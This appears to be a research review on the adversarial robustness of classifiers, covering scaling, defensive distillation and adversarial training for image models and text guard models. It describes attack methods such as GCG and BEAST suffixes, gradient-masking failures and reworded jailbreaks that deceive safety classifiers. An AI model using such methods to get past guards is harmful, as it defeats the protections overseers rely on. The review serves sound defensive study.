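Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, pointed out that an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies the original correctly and no allowed change to the image alters the network's answer. They called the share of images that meet the second condition "perturbation stability". In their experiments with 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but steadily lower stability. As a result, a network five times the basic width was slightly more robust than one ten times the basic width.

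Mądry and colleagues' results fit this account. Under attack, their narrow network kept 55% of its clean accuracy and the wide one 52%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues trace the problem to a setting, λ, in the training objective:

ordinary loss + λ × (the increase in loss that the attack causes).

Developers often tuned λ on a small network to save time and then used the same value for a large one. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that wide networks need a larger λ, and that increasing it lets them benefit from their width. An experiment that trains every model with the small model's settings can therefore underestimate the benefit of size. This finding is compatible with the law of robustness, which only sets a lower bound, because the width study measures what training produces.

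### Weak returns to compute

By 2023 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% to 71%, and the leading networks were very large. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied how much further additional computation could raise it. They trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the loss function, the number of attack steps in training, the length of training and whether they used a million synthetic images. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

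The best robust accuracy at each level of training compute grew roughly as compute to the power 0.01, so ten times the compute raises an accuracy of 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute, but this estimate is very rough because the exponent is rounded to one digit.

Two problems limit how far these results can be extrapolated. When Debenedetti and colleagues followed a published recipe, they got 59.92% robust accuracy instead of the reported 63.58%, a larger difference than their formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. They also had only a million synthetic images. The loss function and other training choices made a large difference without synthetic data, but with it they mattered less and model size mattered more. The small gain from extra compute may therefore partly reflect a shortage of data.

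### Trading parameters for data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had far more data. Across 238 training runs they varied the size of the network, the number of synthetic images and the quality of those images. The networks they used to fit their formulas had 6 to 316 million parameters and saw 5 to 100 million images. One of the formulas for the loss was

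L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the runs. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but neither affects E. Both B and E depend on the quality of the images.

Training compute was about 7,822 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images, so with fixed compute a larger network has to train on fewer images. The best balance depends on image quality. With the worst images, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should use a network 5.4 times as large and about 1.9 times as many images. With good images the exponent was 0.56, which means a network 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. A network learns less from extra images when they are of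 poor quality, so more of the compute should go to parameters.

By this standard, the previous best model was too large, at 267 million parameters. Its robust accuracy was 70.69%. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.59% robust accuracy and 93.11% clean accuracy.

A developer can make the model smaller still by using more training compute. A model with half the optimal number of parameters needs 2.2 times as many images to reach the same loss, which takes only about 10% more compute. This would suit an operator who trains a classifier once and runs it millions of times. But the formula implies a minimum model size for any target loss, because if A/N^α + E is above the target, no amount of data will bring the loss down to it.

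The largest network, WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% robust accuracy after training on 500 million samples. It has 94 layers and an estimated 365 million parameters, based on the sizes of shallower versions. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, compared with somewhat more than 10^21 for this network.

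The ceiling is partly due to flaws in the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. In the study, 727 of the 2,629 images were judged to no longer show what their labels said. Three team members are a small sample, but if some labels no longer match their images, making the network larger cannot bring its score to 100%.

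### Why robust networks need so much data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested how capacity affects robustness, using networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. This limit let them compute certified accuracy, the share of test images on which a network is provably correct under every change up to a given size. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points, while increasing compute alone helped much less.

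These networks could also fit the training images almost perfectly with large safety margins, but did much worse on new images. Prach and Lampert concluded that "the capacity is not the current bottleneck", although they expect larger models to help once there is far more data.

Their explanation is that ordinary classifiers use faint patterns that robust ones cannot rely on. They removed the 512 directions in which the CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on this remainder still classified about 85% of test images correctly. An attacker can erase such faint patterns with small changes, so a robust network has to use the strong ones, which generalise poorly. The 16 strongest directions carry 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network given only those classified about 43% of test images correctly. A text guard might have a similar problem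 if it relies on telltale words that an attacker can easily replace, but these experiments do not test that.

### The best models in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, still ranked the 2024 record holder, WideResNet-94-16, first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June. The runner-up is the same network with an added operation. It scores higher on AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but its accuracy fell to 73.10% under a stronger attack that accounts for that operation.

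A harder task can outweigh any benefit of a larger model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes where CIFAR-10 has ten, the best model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.67%. It has the same architecture as the 267-million-parameter network that scored 70.69% on CIFAR-10.

Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models, matched by architecture or to a close relative where possible. Models built to resist slight changes to every pixel were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models on clean CIFAR-10 images, 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

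### A low minimum and diminishing returns

Better data and training, rather than size, account for most of the progress since 2017. Mądry and colleagues' wide network had about 46 million parameters, judging by its layer widths, and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under PGD. The network that reached 71.59% in 2024, on the generally tougher AutoAttack, was less than twice as large. A 36-million-parameter design, smaller than the 2017 network, ranked ninth on the leaderboard in June 2026. Going from 79 million to about 365 million parameters, with more data and compute, then added only 2.1 points.

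Results on image classifiers therefore support the claim that size helps, but with quickly diminishing returns. They also suggest that a given level of robustness requires a minimum size, but on MNIST that minimum was at most a few hundred thousand parameters, and pruning may lower it. Above the minimum, adding data or improving training is often a more efficient way to gain robustness than adding parameters.

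How a developer makes a classifier small may matter as much as its final size. The narrow CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained from the start, was nearly as robust as the wide one and lost mostly clean accuracy. A developer who prunes a network and checks only its clean accuracy can lose robustness without noticing.

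## Distillation as a defence: the failure of 2016 and the later versions

A developer can also make a small classifier by distilling a large one. In 2016 two researchers broke a defence built on distillation, but the student in that defence was exactly as large as its teacher, so the result does not count against distilled guards. Later experiments with much smaller students showed that a small student can inherit most of a robust teacher's robustness, but that minor changes in its training can destroy that robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

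### Defensive distillation step by step

The last layer of a classifier is usually a softmax. It receives one score per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class i = exp(z_i/T) / (the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all classes j).

Here z_i is the logit of class i, and T is the temperature, a constant normally set to 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a classifier that only tells sevens from ones gives an image a logit of 10 for "seven" and 6 for "one". The softmax then gives "seven" a probability of 98% at T = 1, 55% at T = 20 and 51% at T = 100.

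Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a network on the labelled images at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, called soft labels. A badly written seven might get 0.6 for "seven" and 0.4 for "one".
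3. Train a second network on the same images with the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

Earlier researchers had used distillation to shrink networks. Papernot and colleagues gave both networks the same architecture because they wanted "resilience instead of compression".

They expected the soft labels to stop the second network from fitting individual images too tightly, and the high temperature to make its output less sensitive to small changes in the input. To test this, they used an attack that ranks pixels by their effect on the network's output and changes up to 112 of the most useful ones. They ran the attack 900 times on each network, once for each of the nine wrong labels of 100 images. The table shows how often the attack produced the intended wrong label.

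| Training temperature | Attack success on MNIST | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The main result was a fall in the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%, or about four successes in 900 attempts. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The results at T = 1 were a warning sign, though, because soft labels without a raised temperature barely helped on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded more often than with no distillation. The protection came from the temperature, not from anything the second network had learned from the first.

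### Flat outputs and an unmoved boundary

Papernot and colleagues derived that a higher temperature T makes a network's output less sensitive to its input, but their derivation holds the logits fixed, and training changes them. The softmax divides each logit by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger, and these remain large when the operator sets T back to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the effect on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

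Large logits make the softmax almost flat. If two classes have logits 40 and 0, the second class gets a probability of about e^−40, or 4 × 10^−18, at T = 1. The slope of the softmax, meaning how fast the first class's probability p changes with its logit, is p(1 − p), which is also about 4 × 10^−18. Once the gap between the logits exceeds about 104, the computer rounds the slope to zero because it is too small for the usual 32-bit number format.

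Many attacks work by following this slope, or gradient, from the original image towards the wrong answer. If the gradient is zero, they have no direction to follow, so they stop. Papernot and colleagues found that the average gradient of the network distilled at T = 100 was below 10^−40 on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the network without distillation. They took these tiny gradients as a sign of a smoother and safer network.

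Yet multiplying the logits does not move the decision boundary. If one network's logits are exactly 100 times another's, both networks choose the same class for every image, so the same altered images deceive them. Only their probabilities differ. In the network with the larger logits, the probabilities hardly change around most images and then jump at the boundary, where their slope is 100 times as steep as in the other network. The law of robustness measures smoothness by the steepest slope anywhere, and by that measure the network with the larger logits is much less smooth.

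### The attacks and the replies

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack. They divided the logits by T before computing the gradient, to restore it to a usable size, and made two other small changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images against a network distilled at T = 100, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86%, changing about 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation helped.

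Days later, two of the defence's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), published a short report in its favour, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They tested it against a second well-known attack, which changes every pixel slightly in a single step. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%. But this attack was also older than the defence, and they did not test the repaired attack.

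A second paper that year, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), refuted the defence more thoroughly. It introduced three new attacks, each of which minimised a different measure of how much an image had changed. All three succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some of the changes had to be larger than for ordinary networks. The average straight-line distance between the original and altered images rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. If the temperature were responsible, higher temperatures should have required larger changes, but on MNIST the correlation between temperature and the size of the change was −0.05.

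Carlini and Wagner also made the distilled network misclassify images without using its gradients. They altered images until an ordinary network misclassified them with high confidence, then gave the same images to the distilled network. When the ordinary network's confidence in the wrong class was high enough, the distilled network misclassified all of the images too. This would be expected if the two networks have nearly the same decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why dividing the logits by T did not make the single-step attack work.

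By May 2017 the inventors had accepted that attackers could evade the defence. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, attributed part of the failure to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors. They proposed a new version that keeps T at 1 throughout. The first network classifies each training image 20 times with some of its neurons switched off at random, and the spread of its answers measures its uncertainty. The second network learns to put uncertain inputs in an extra class for outliers. On MNIST, the new version handled most altered images correctly when the changes were small, but its clean accuracy was about one point lower. One of the three attacks could still evade the defence at some settings, and Papernot and McDaniel described their evaluation as preliminary.

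The attack success rate of 0.45% was correct for the attack that produced it, but it was almost no guide to how the defence would perform against the next attack. A network of any size can mask its gradients, so a result like this could mislead testers about a large guard or a small one. Masking would protect a guard especially poorly, because someone who rewords a prompt by hand doesn't need gradients. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone who proposes a defence to find out why existing attacks fail on it, since the reason may be superficial.

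### Small students of robust teachers

Another, simpler weakness of defensive distillation was that its teacher was not robust. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) studied small students with robust teachers. The student was usually MobileNetV2, which has 2.3 million parameters and was designed for phones. The teachers were ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters) and WideResNet-34-10 (46.2 million). The table shows the CIFAR-10 results when the student trained only on unaltered images and the teacher's probabilities. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when an attack changes its output.

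| Teacher (robust accuracy) | Student | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training (0.0%) | ResNet-18 | 94.92% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training (0.0%) | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (44.46%) | ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (44.46%) | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
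| WideResNet, adversarial training (45.75%) | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES (56.61%) | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |

Students distilled from a non-robust teacher were not robust either, whatever their size. MobileNetV2, distilled from the adversarially trained ResNet-18 using only unaltered images, kept 86% of the teacher's robust accuracy, a loss of 6.3 points. A student as large as the teacher lost 4.3 points, so the smaller network accounts for only about two points of MobileNetV2's loss, and distilling on unaltered images accounts for the rest.

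The WideResNet teachers were at least as robust as ResNet-18 but passed on far less robustness to their students. The most worrying case in the table is the student of the adversarially trained WideResNet. Its clean accuracy was eight points higher than its teacher's, so it would look like an improvement on an ordinary benchmark, but its robust accuracy was 5.46%, compared with the teacher's 45.75%. Critics suspect this pattern in compact guards. The cause is less clear, because the same small network did well under a different teacher, and Goldblum and colleagues did not report a large student of the same WideResNet for comparison.

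One cause they could isolate was λ, the weight on the true labels in the general distillation formula. The table shows how λ affected MobileNetV2 when its teacher was the adversarially trained ResNet-18.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| 0.01 | 82.93% | 28.36% |
| 0.05 | 91.58% | 9.65% |
| 0.10 | 92.34% | 7.96% |
| 0.50 | 92.14% | 2.73% |

A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose 0.10 from these values and lose four-fifths of the robustness. The network is the same size in every row, so the weighting of the objective alone can make a student more accurate on the benchmark but less robust. The values do not carry over directly to other recipes, because Goldblum and colleagues also multiply the teacher's term by the square of the temperature. Developers of distilled guards may use the same kind of mixed objective, but these experiments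 cover only images.

### Adding attacks to distillation

Goldblum and colleagues' remedy, adversarially robust distillation, combines distillation with adversarial training. In its simplest form, it minimises the average of

divergence between student(x + δ) and teacher(x),

where x is an image and δ is the allowed change that most increases the student's error. The teacher sees the original image and the student sees the attacked one, so the student learns to give the teacher's answer even under attack. Training takes about 41 hours on their hardware, the same as ordinary adversarial training, compared with about 5 hours for distillation on unaltered images.

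With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, MobileNetV2's robust accuracy rose from 21.69% to 50.42%. The student reached 89% of the teacher's robust accuracy with 5% of its parameters and 1.4% of its computation per image. On CIFAR-100, the student's robust accuracy was 1.30% after distillation on unaltered images and 27.64% with the new method (with a small weight on the true labels), close to the teacher's 28.36%.

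Most of this robustness comes from training on attacked images. Adversarial training without a teacher gave MobileNetV2 a robust accuracy of 46.90%, so the WideResNet teacher added about 3.5 points. With an ordinary teacher, robust accuracy was slightly lower, at 42.51% or 44.61% depending on the teacher's architecture. Using a more robust teacher also helped little. The WideResNet was 12 points more robust than the adversarially trained ResNet-18, but MobileNetV2 scored 50.42% with the WideResNet as its teacher and 50.22% with the ResNet-18. The ResNet-18's student was more robust than the ResNet-18 itself, so the method must do more than copy the teacher's robustness.

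Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, trained the student on the robust teacher's probabilities instead of the true labels, and used the same probabilities to find the attacks. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, which allows a comparison of the three architectures under a stronger test. The parameter counts in the table are the ones Goldblum and colleagues give for the same designs.

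| Network | Parameters | TRADES, no teacher: clean | TRADES, no teacher: robust | Distilled: clean | Distilled: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 80.57% | 47.17% | 83.40% | 50.17% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 81.93% | 49.23% | 83.38% | 51.49% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (the teacher) | 46.2 million | 84.92% | 53.08% | | |

Without a teacher, a network with a twentieth of the parameters was 4.4 points less accurate than the larger network on clean images and 5.9 points less accurate under attack. Distillation reduced these gaps to 1.5 and 2.9 points. The student's gap was still 1.4 points wider under attack than on clean images, which fits the suspicion about compact guards but is far from the collapse in Goldblum and colleagues' worst case.

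The type of soft label mattered more than the size of the student. When Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on probabilities from an ordinary teacher instead of a robust one, its robust accuracy fell from 51.49% to 42.87% and its clean accuracy rose from 83.38% to 85.02%.

### Is the gap in size to blame?

Zi and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-18 student with six different teachers. As the teachers grew from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10, the student's robust accuracy rose from 50.75% to 51.49%. With the largest teacher, WideResNet-70-16, it dropped to 50.27%, even though that teacher was the most robust of the six. The researchers called this robust saturation and suggested that a very large teacher becomes too complex for a small student to learn from.

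The evidence for this explanation was weak. Results across the six teachers differed by at most 1.2 points. Zi and colleagues had also trained the four smaller teachers with TRADES but taken the two largest from another research team, so the teachers differed in training as well as size.

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (December 2025), Lee and Chung tested the explanation with stronger teachers, including the record holder on RobustBench. The student was again ResNet-18, and they measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. In the teachers' names, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

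| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 68% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 20% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 15% |

WideResNet-28-10, the smallest of the four teachers, produced the worst student, though it should have produced one of the best if the gap in size were the problem. Students trained with it or with the record holder did worse than the same student trained without a teacher, which scored 46.46% using TRADES alone. Lee and Chung conclude that the capacity gap cannot fully explain why robustness sometimes fails to transfer.

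Lee and Chung attribute this to the teacher's confidence. During training, the student faces attacks designed to deceive it. Lee and Chung call an example transferable if the attack on the student also pushes the teacher's output towards what it would give under an attack of its own. The last column of the table gives the share of these examples in the training set. The two harmful teachers usually still gave the right answer with high confidence, so their soft labels were almost the same as the plain labels and added little guidance. Their students then showed robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. These students lost 5.4 and 7.0 points between their best point and the end of training, compared with 0.2 or less for the other two.

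A correlation across four teachers could have many causes, but Lee and Chung also ran an experiment in which they mixed increasing proportions of the true labels into the outputs of a helpful teacher, WideResNet-70-16. As the soft labels became more certain, the student's answers under attack varied more from one training set to another.

They then gave less weight to examples on which the teacher was certain. With the two harmful teachers, this raised the ResNet-18 student to about 50.3%, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method. MobileNetV2, which has a fifth of ResNet-18's parameters, reached 49.88% and 48.29% with the same teachers, between half a point and two points lower.

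### Images that small networks do not learn

Five months later the same two researchers restored the student's size to the explanation. For *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each design on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starting points each. They stopped each network at its peak robust accuracy and counted the training images that all 60 networks of a design misclassified under attack. Out of 50,000 images, the count was 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. The decline was similar on CIFAR-100, from 14,727 for MobileNetV2 to 1,652 for WideResNet-28-10.

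Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable, but a small network can fit them if training continues. When they gave the unlearnable images random labels, ResNet-18 still reached nearly 100% accuracy on them under attack. Its robust accuracy on new images declined just as it did with the correct labels, which suggests that the network had memorised the images without learning anything useful. Random labels on an equal number of learnable images reduced robust accuracy on new images much more. A small network is therefore limited by what it can learn in a way that generalises, not by how many images it can store.

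This fits the earlier finding about confidence. A large teacher may classify an image with high confidence because it has learned a pattern that the student cannot represent. The student can match that confidence only by memorising accidental details of the image, which an attacker can then exploit. If the teacher's confidence is low, the student does not need to memorise the image. Lee and Chung prove that both outcomes occur in a simplified two-layer network. But their proof assumes that the student cannot detect one of the two useful patterns in the data, so it does not show that small networks have this limitation.

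They also tested the idea on a wide range of published teachers. A teacher's uncertainty about the unlearnable images had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's final robustness, while the teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict it. Students trained by five different distillation methods had an average robust accuracy of 40.68% with a confident teacher and 50.59% with an uncertain one, although the uncertain teacher was eight points less robust. The students' clean accuracies were 84.33% and 85.10%, a difference of less than one point, so a clean test would not have revealed the ten-point difference in robustness.

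The two papers are compatible. The 2025 paper rejects the size gap between teacher and student as a sufficient explanation. According to the 2026 paper, the student's own size determines which images it cannot learn, and the teacher's confidence determines how much harm those images do. MobileNetV2 has 72% more unlearnable images than ResNet-18, so a confident teacher would be expected to hurt it more, but the 2025 results do not show this. Under adversarially robust distillation from the two harmful teachers, ResNet-18 scored 4.8 and 5.7 points below its TRADES score, and MobileNetV2 scored 5.3 and 5.0 points below its own. The number of unlearnable images may matter less than whether there are any.

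How much the student's size matters also depends on the strength of the attack. For ResNet-18, only 38 training images were unlearnable when the attacker could change each pixel by 2 of 255 brightness levels, compared with 5,217 at 8 levels and 7,865 at 10. The choice of teacher also mattered more under the stronger attack. Across four teachers, the students' robust accuracies differed by at most two points at 2 levels and by almost 14 at 8. So a compact model could look as good as a large one under a mild attack but fall behind under a stronger one.

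Even so, the students in these experiments had not reached the limit for networks of their size. The best distilled ResNet-18 in the 2025 paper had a robust accuracy of 52.69%. In 2026, Lee and Chung's teachers included a published model that is a close variant of ResNet-18, trained with a large set of generated images. It scores 58.50%, higher than the WideResNet-34-10 that produced the best student in the comparison of four teachers.

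## Text classifiers from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters under attack

Harm detectors classify text, and an attacker can add, move or replace words in ways that have no counterpart in an image. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the main controlled test of how size affects the robustness of text classifiers. Size alone did not reliably make the classifiers harder to deceive, while adversarial training made classifiers of every size robust to the attack used in training. Larger classifiers had an advantage when the attack then changed slightly.

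### Two model families, six tasks and three attacks

The study used two families of language models. Pythia consists of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens, so the models differ in little except size. Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, is a more capable family whose training is less well documented. The study used its models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. To turn a model into a classifier, the researchers replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a much smaller one that chooses a class. As a result, the smallest Pythia classifier has 7.6 million parameters and the largest 11.6 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 labelled examples per task:

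- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful and Harmless: in which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful, or more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: which of these two words is longer?

None of these tasks is quite the same as a guard model's. Harmless is the closest in subject, and Spam is the closest in form, because its classifier filters single messages that someone may have written to get past it.

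Each of the three attacks adds a short string of tokens to the end of the text. The simplest tries random strings. GCG uses the classifier's gradients to search for a string that produces the wrong answer, and BEAST searches using only the classifier's outputs. GCG and BEAST are adaptive attacks, since they search for a new string for every example and classifier. The added string does not change the correct answer. The instructions for PasswordMatch and WordLength are to ignore anything after the passwords or words, and for the other tasks the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

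The attack success rate is calculated only on examples that the classifier got right before the attack, so that a weak classifier's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes for the attacker. This only partly corrects for weak classifiers. The smallest Pythia classifier scores 59.4% on Harmless, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its correct answers are probably lucky guesses that almost any disturbance could overturn.

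### The effect of size without adversarial training

The table gives the lowest clean accuracy that the researchers recorded for the smallest and largest classifiers of each family.

| Task | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| IMDB | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
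| Harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | 99.5% | 99.5% | not tested | not tested |
| WordLength | 87.6% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

The IMDB results give the strongest support for the suspicion about compact guards. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Given their clean accuracies, the small classifier got almost nothing right under attack, while the large one still got more than about 76% right (0.955 × 0.8). The accuracy gap between them therefore grew from 9 points on clean reviews to more than 70 under attack. But some of this difference may arise because the small classifier was worse at classifying reviews to begin with.

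Spam is a cleaner comparison, because the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers differ by only one point in accuracy on unaltered emails. The trend did not hold on Spam, where increasing the size more than fiftyfold, from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters, made GCG more successful. On WordLength, size gave no protection, although the largest classifier was 8 points more accurate than the smallest on unaltered examples.

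Size mattered less in the Qwen2.5 family. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam or clearly on Helpful. Howe and colleagues suspect that size mattered less partly because Qwen2.5's pretraining set was very large and much of it came from larger models. If so, a small model can gain some robustness from its pretraining data.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) also found no consistent relationship between the size of fine-tuned classifiers and their robustness. Average attack success fell with size in two older model families, BERT and RoBERTa, and rose with size in a third, GPT-2. Every model's average was between about 42% and 47%.

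### Adversarial training at every size

The researchers then trained the classifiers against attacks. Each round had four steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current version of the classifier as the target.
2. Add the attacked examples to a pool that grows from round to round.
3. Draw 1,000 examples for training. Up to 800 come from the pool, with preference for recent ones and those the classifier finds hard, and the rest are unaltered.
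4. Train the classifier on these examples and save a copy for testing.

The attack also grew stronger during training, from 8 search steps per example to 64, because a fixed attack would soon have stopped finding mistakes. The main tests used 128 steps.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for classifiers of every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers by 8 to 13 points. Large classifiers that started out more robust remained so, but the gap did not widen.

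Resisting this kind of attack therefore does not require a large model. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the study's public data and applied a stricter test on Spam. To pass, a training run had to reduce GCG's success rate to 10% or less, keep it there at the next checkpoint, and keep clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs passed, including both runs of the 7.6-million-parameter classifier.

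### Fewer examples but more computation

Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each example takes more computation to attack and train on. Canale registered the method of analysis before looking at the outcomes, then estimated both effects. Across eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the computation needed to pass the 10% test on Spam grew roughly as N^0.60 and the number of training examples fell as N^−0.42, where N is the number of parameters.

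According to these estimates, a classifier ten times as large needs 38% as many examples and about four times the computation. Adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest. The estimated exponents for computation on IMDB, PasswordMatch and WordLength were lower, between 0.35 and 0.49.

The training schedule probably biases the comparison in favor of the larger classifiers. Howe and colleagues wanted to spend similar amounts of computation at each size, so they trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five. The attack strengthened gradually over each model's full run, so by the fifth round the largest model was training against attacks of 64 steps and the smallest against attacks of about 13. A small classifier that spends its early rounds on weak attacks may seem to need more examples than it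 would on a better schedule. Canale points out this bias and separately analyzes the four smallest sizes, which shared one schedule. The exponent for computation there was 0.25, but its 95% interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the exponent is positive or negative.

### When the attack changes

A developer rarely knows which attacks a guard will face. To measure how well robustness transfers, the study trained classifiers against one attack and tested them against another.

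| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Robustness carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST, which is weaker | Robustness carried over at every size |
| Random strings | GCG | Small classifiers gained more than large ones, but stayed easy to deceive |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string inserted 90% of the way through | Large classifiers kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
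| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | Robustness did not carry over reliably at any size |

The fourth row is the study's best evidence that size helps. Classifiers of different sizes performed similarly against the familiar attack, but their results differed when the researchers moved the string a short way into the text. A small guard could therefore do well against its developer's own attacks but worse than a large guard against a variation on them. The size at which this happens depends on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 classifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, coped with the moved string on Spam but not on Harmless, which is much harder.

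Larger classifiers lost their advantage when the researchers moved the string to the start of the text. The test took a lot of compute, so they ran it only once for each classifier, but an attacker could easily make the same change. A jailbreak that rewrites a request as a story differs from the training attacks far more than a string in a new position does. These results suggest that a larger model trained against one narrow attack would probably not resist such a jailbreak either.

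The third row shows that the attack used in training strongly affects robustness. Training on random strings cut GCG's success rate against small classifiers from more than 95% to less than 75%. Large classifiers learned less from the random strings, perhaps because most of the strings already had no effect on them. In Canale's reanalysis, no classifier trained this way, whatever its size, got GCG's success rate below 10% on any of the four tasks. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

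Training against several attacks at once may help more than using a larger model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied models that score text, such as the reward models that rate chatbot answers during training. Training against one type of attack often failed to protect against others. Combining training methods made the models more robust, sometimes even against an attack that one of the methods specifically targeted, and also improved their ordinary performance.

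### Who gains more from extra computation

Howe and colleagues also compared how attackers and defenders benefit from using more computation. The horizontal axis of their plot shows the computation used for adversarial training, and the vertical axis shows the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single input. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line.

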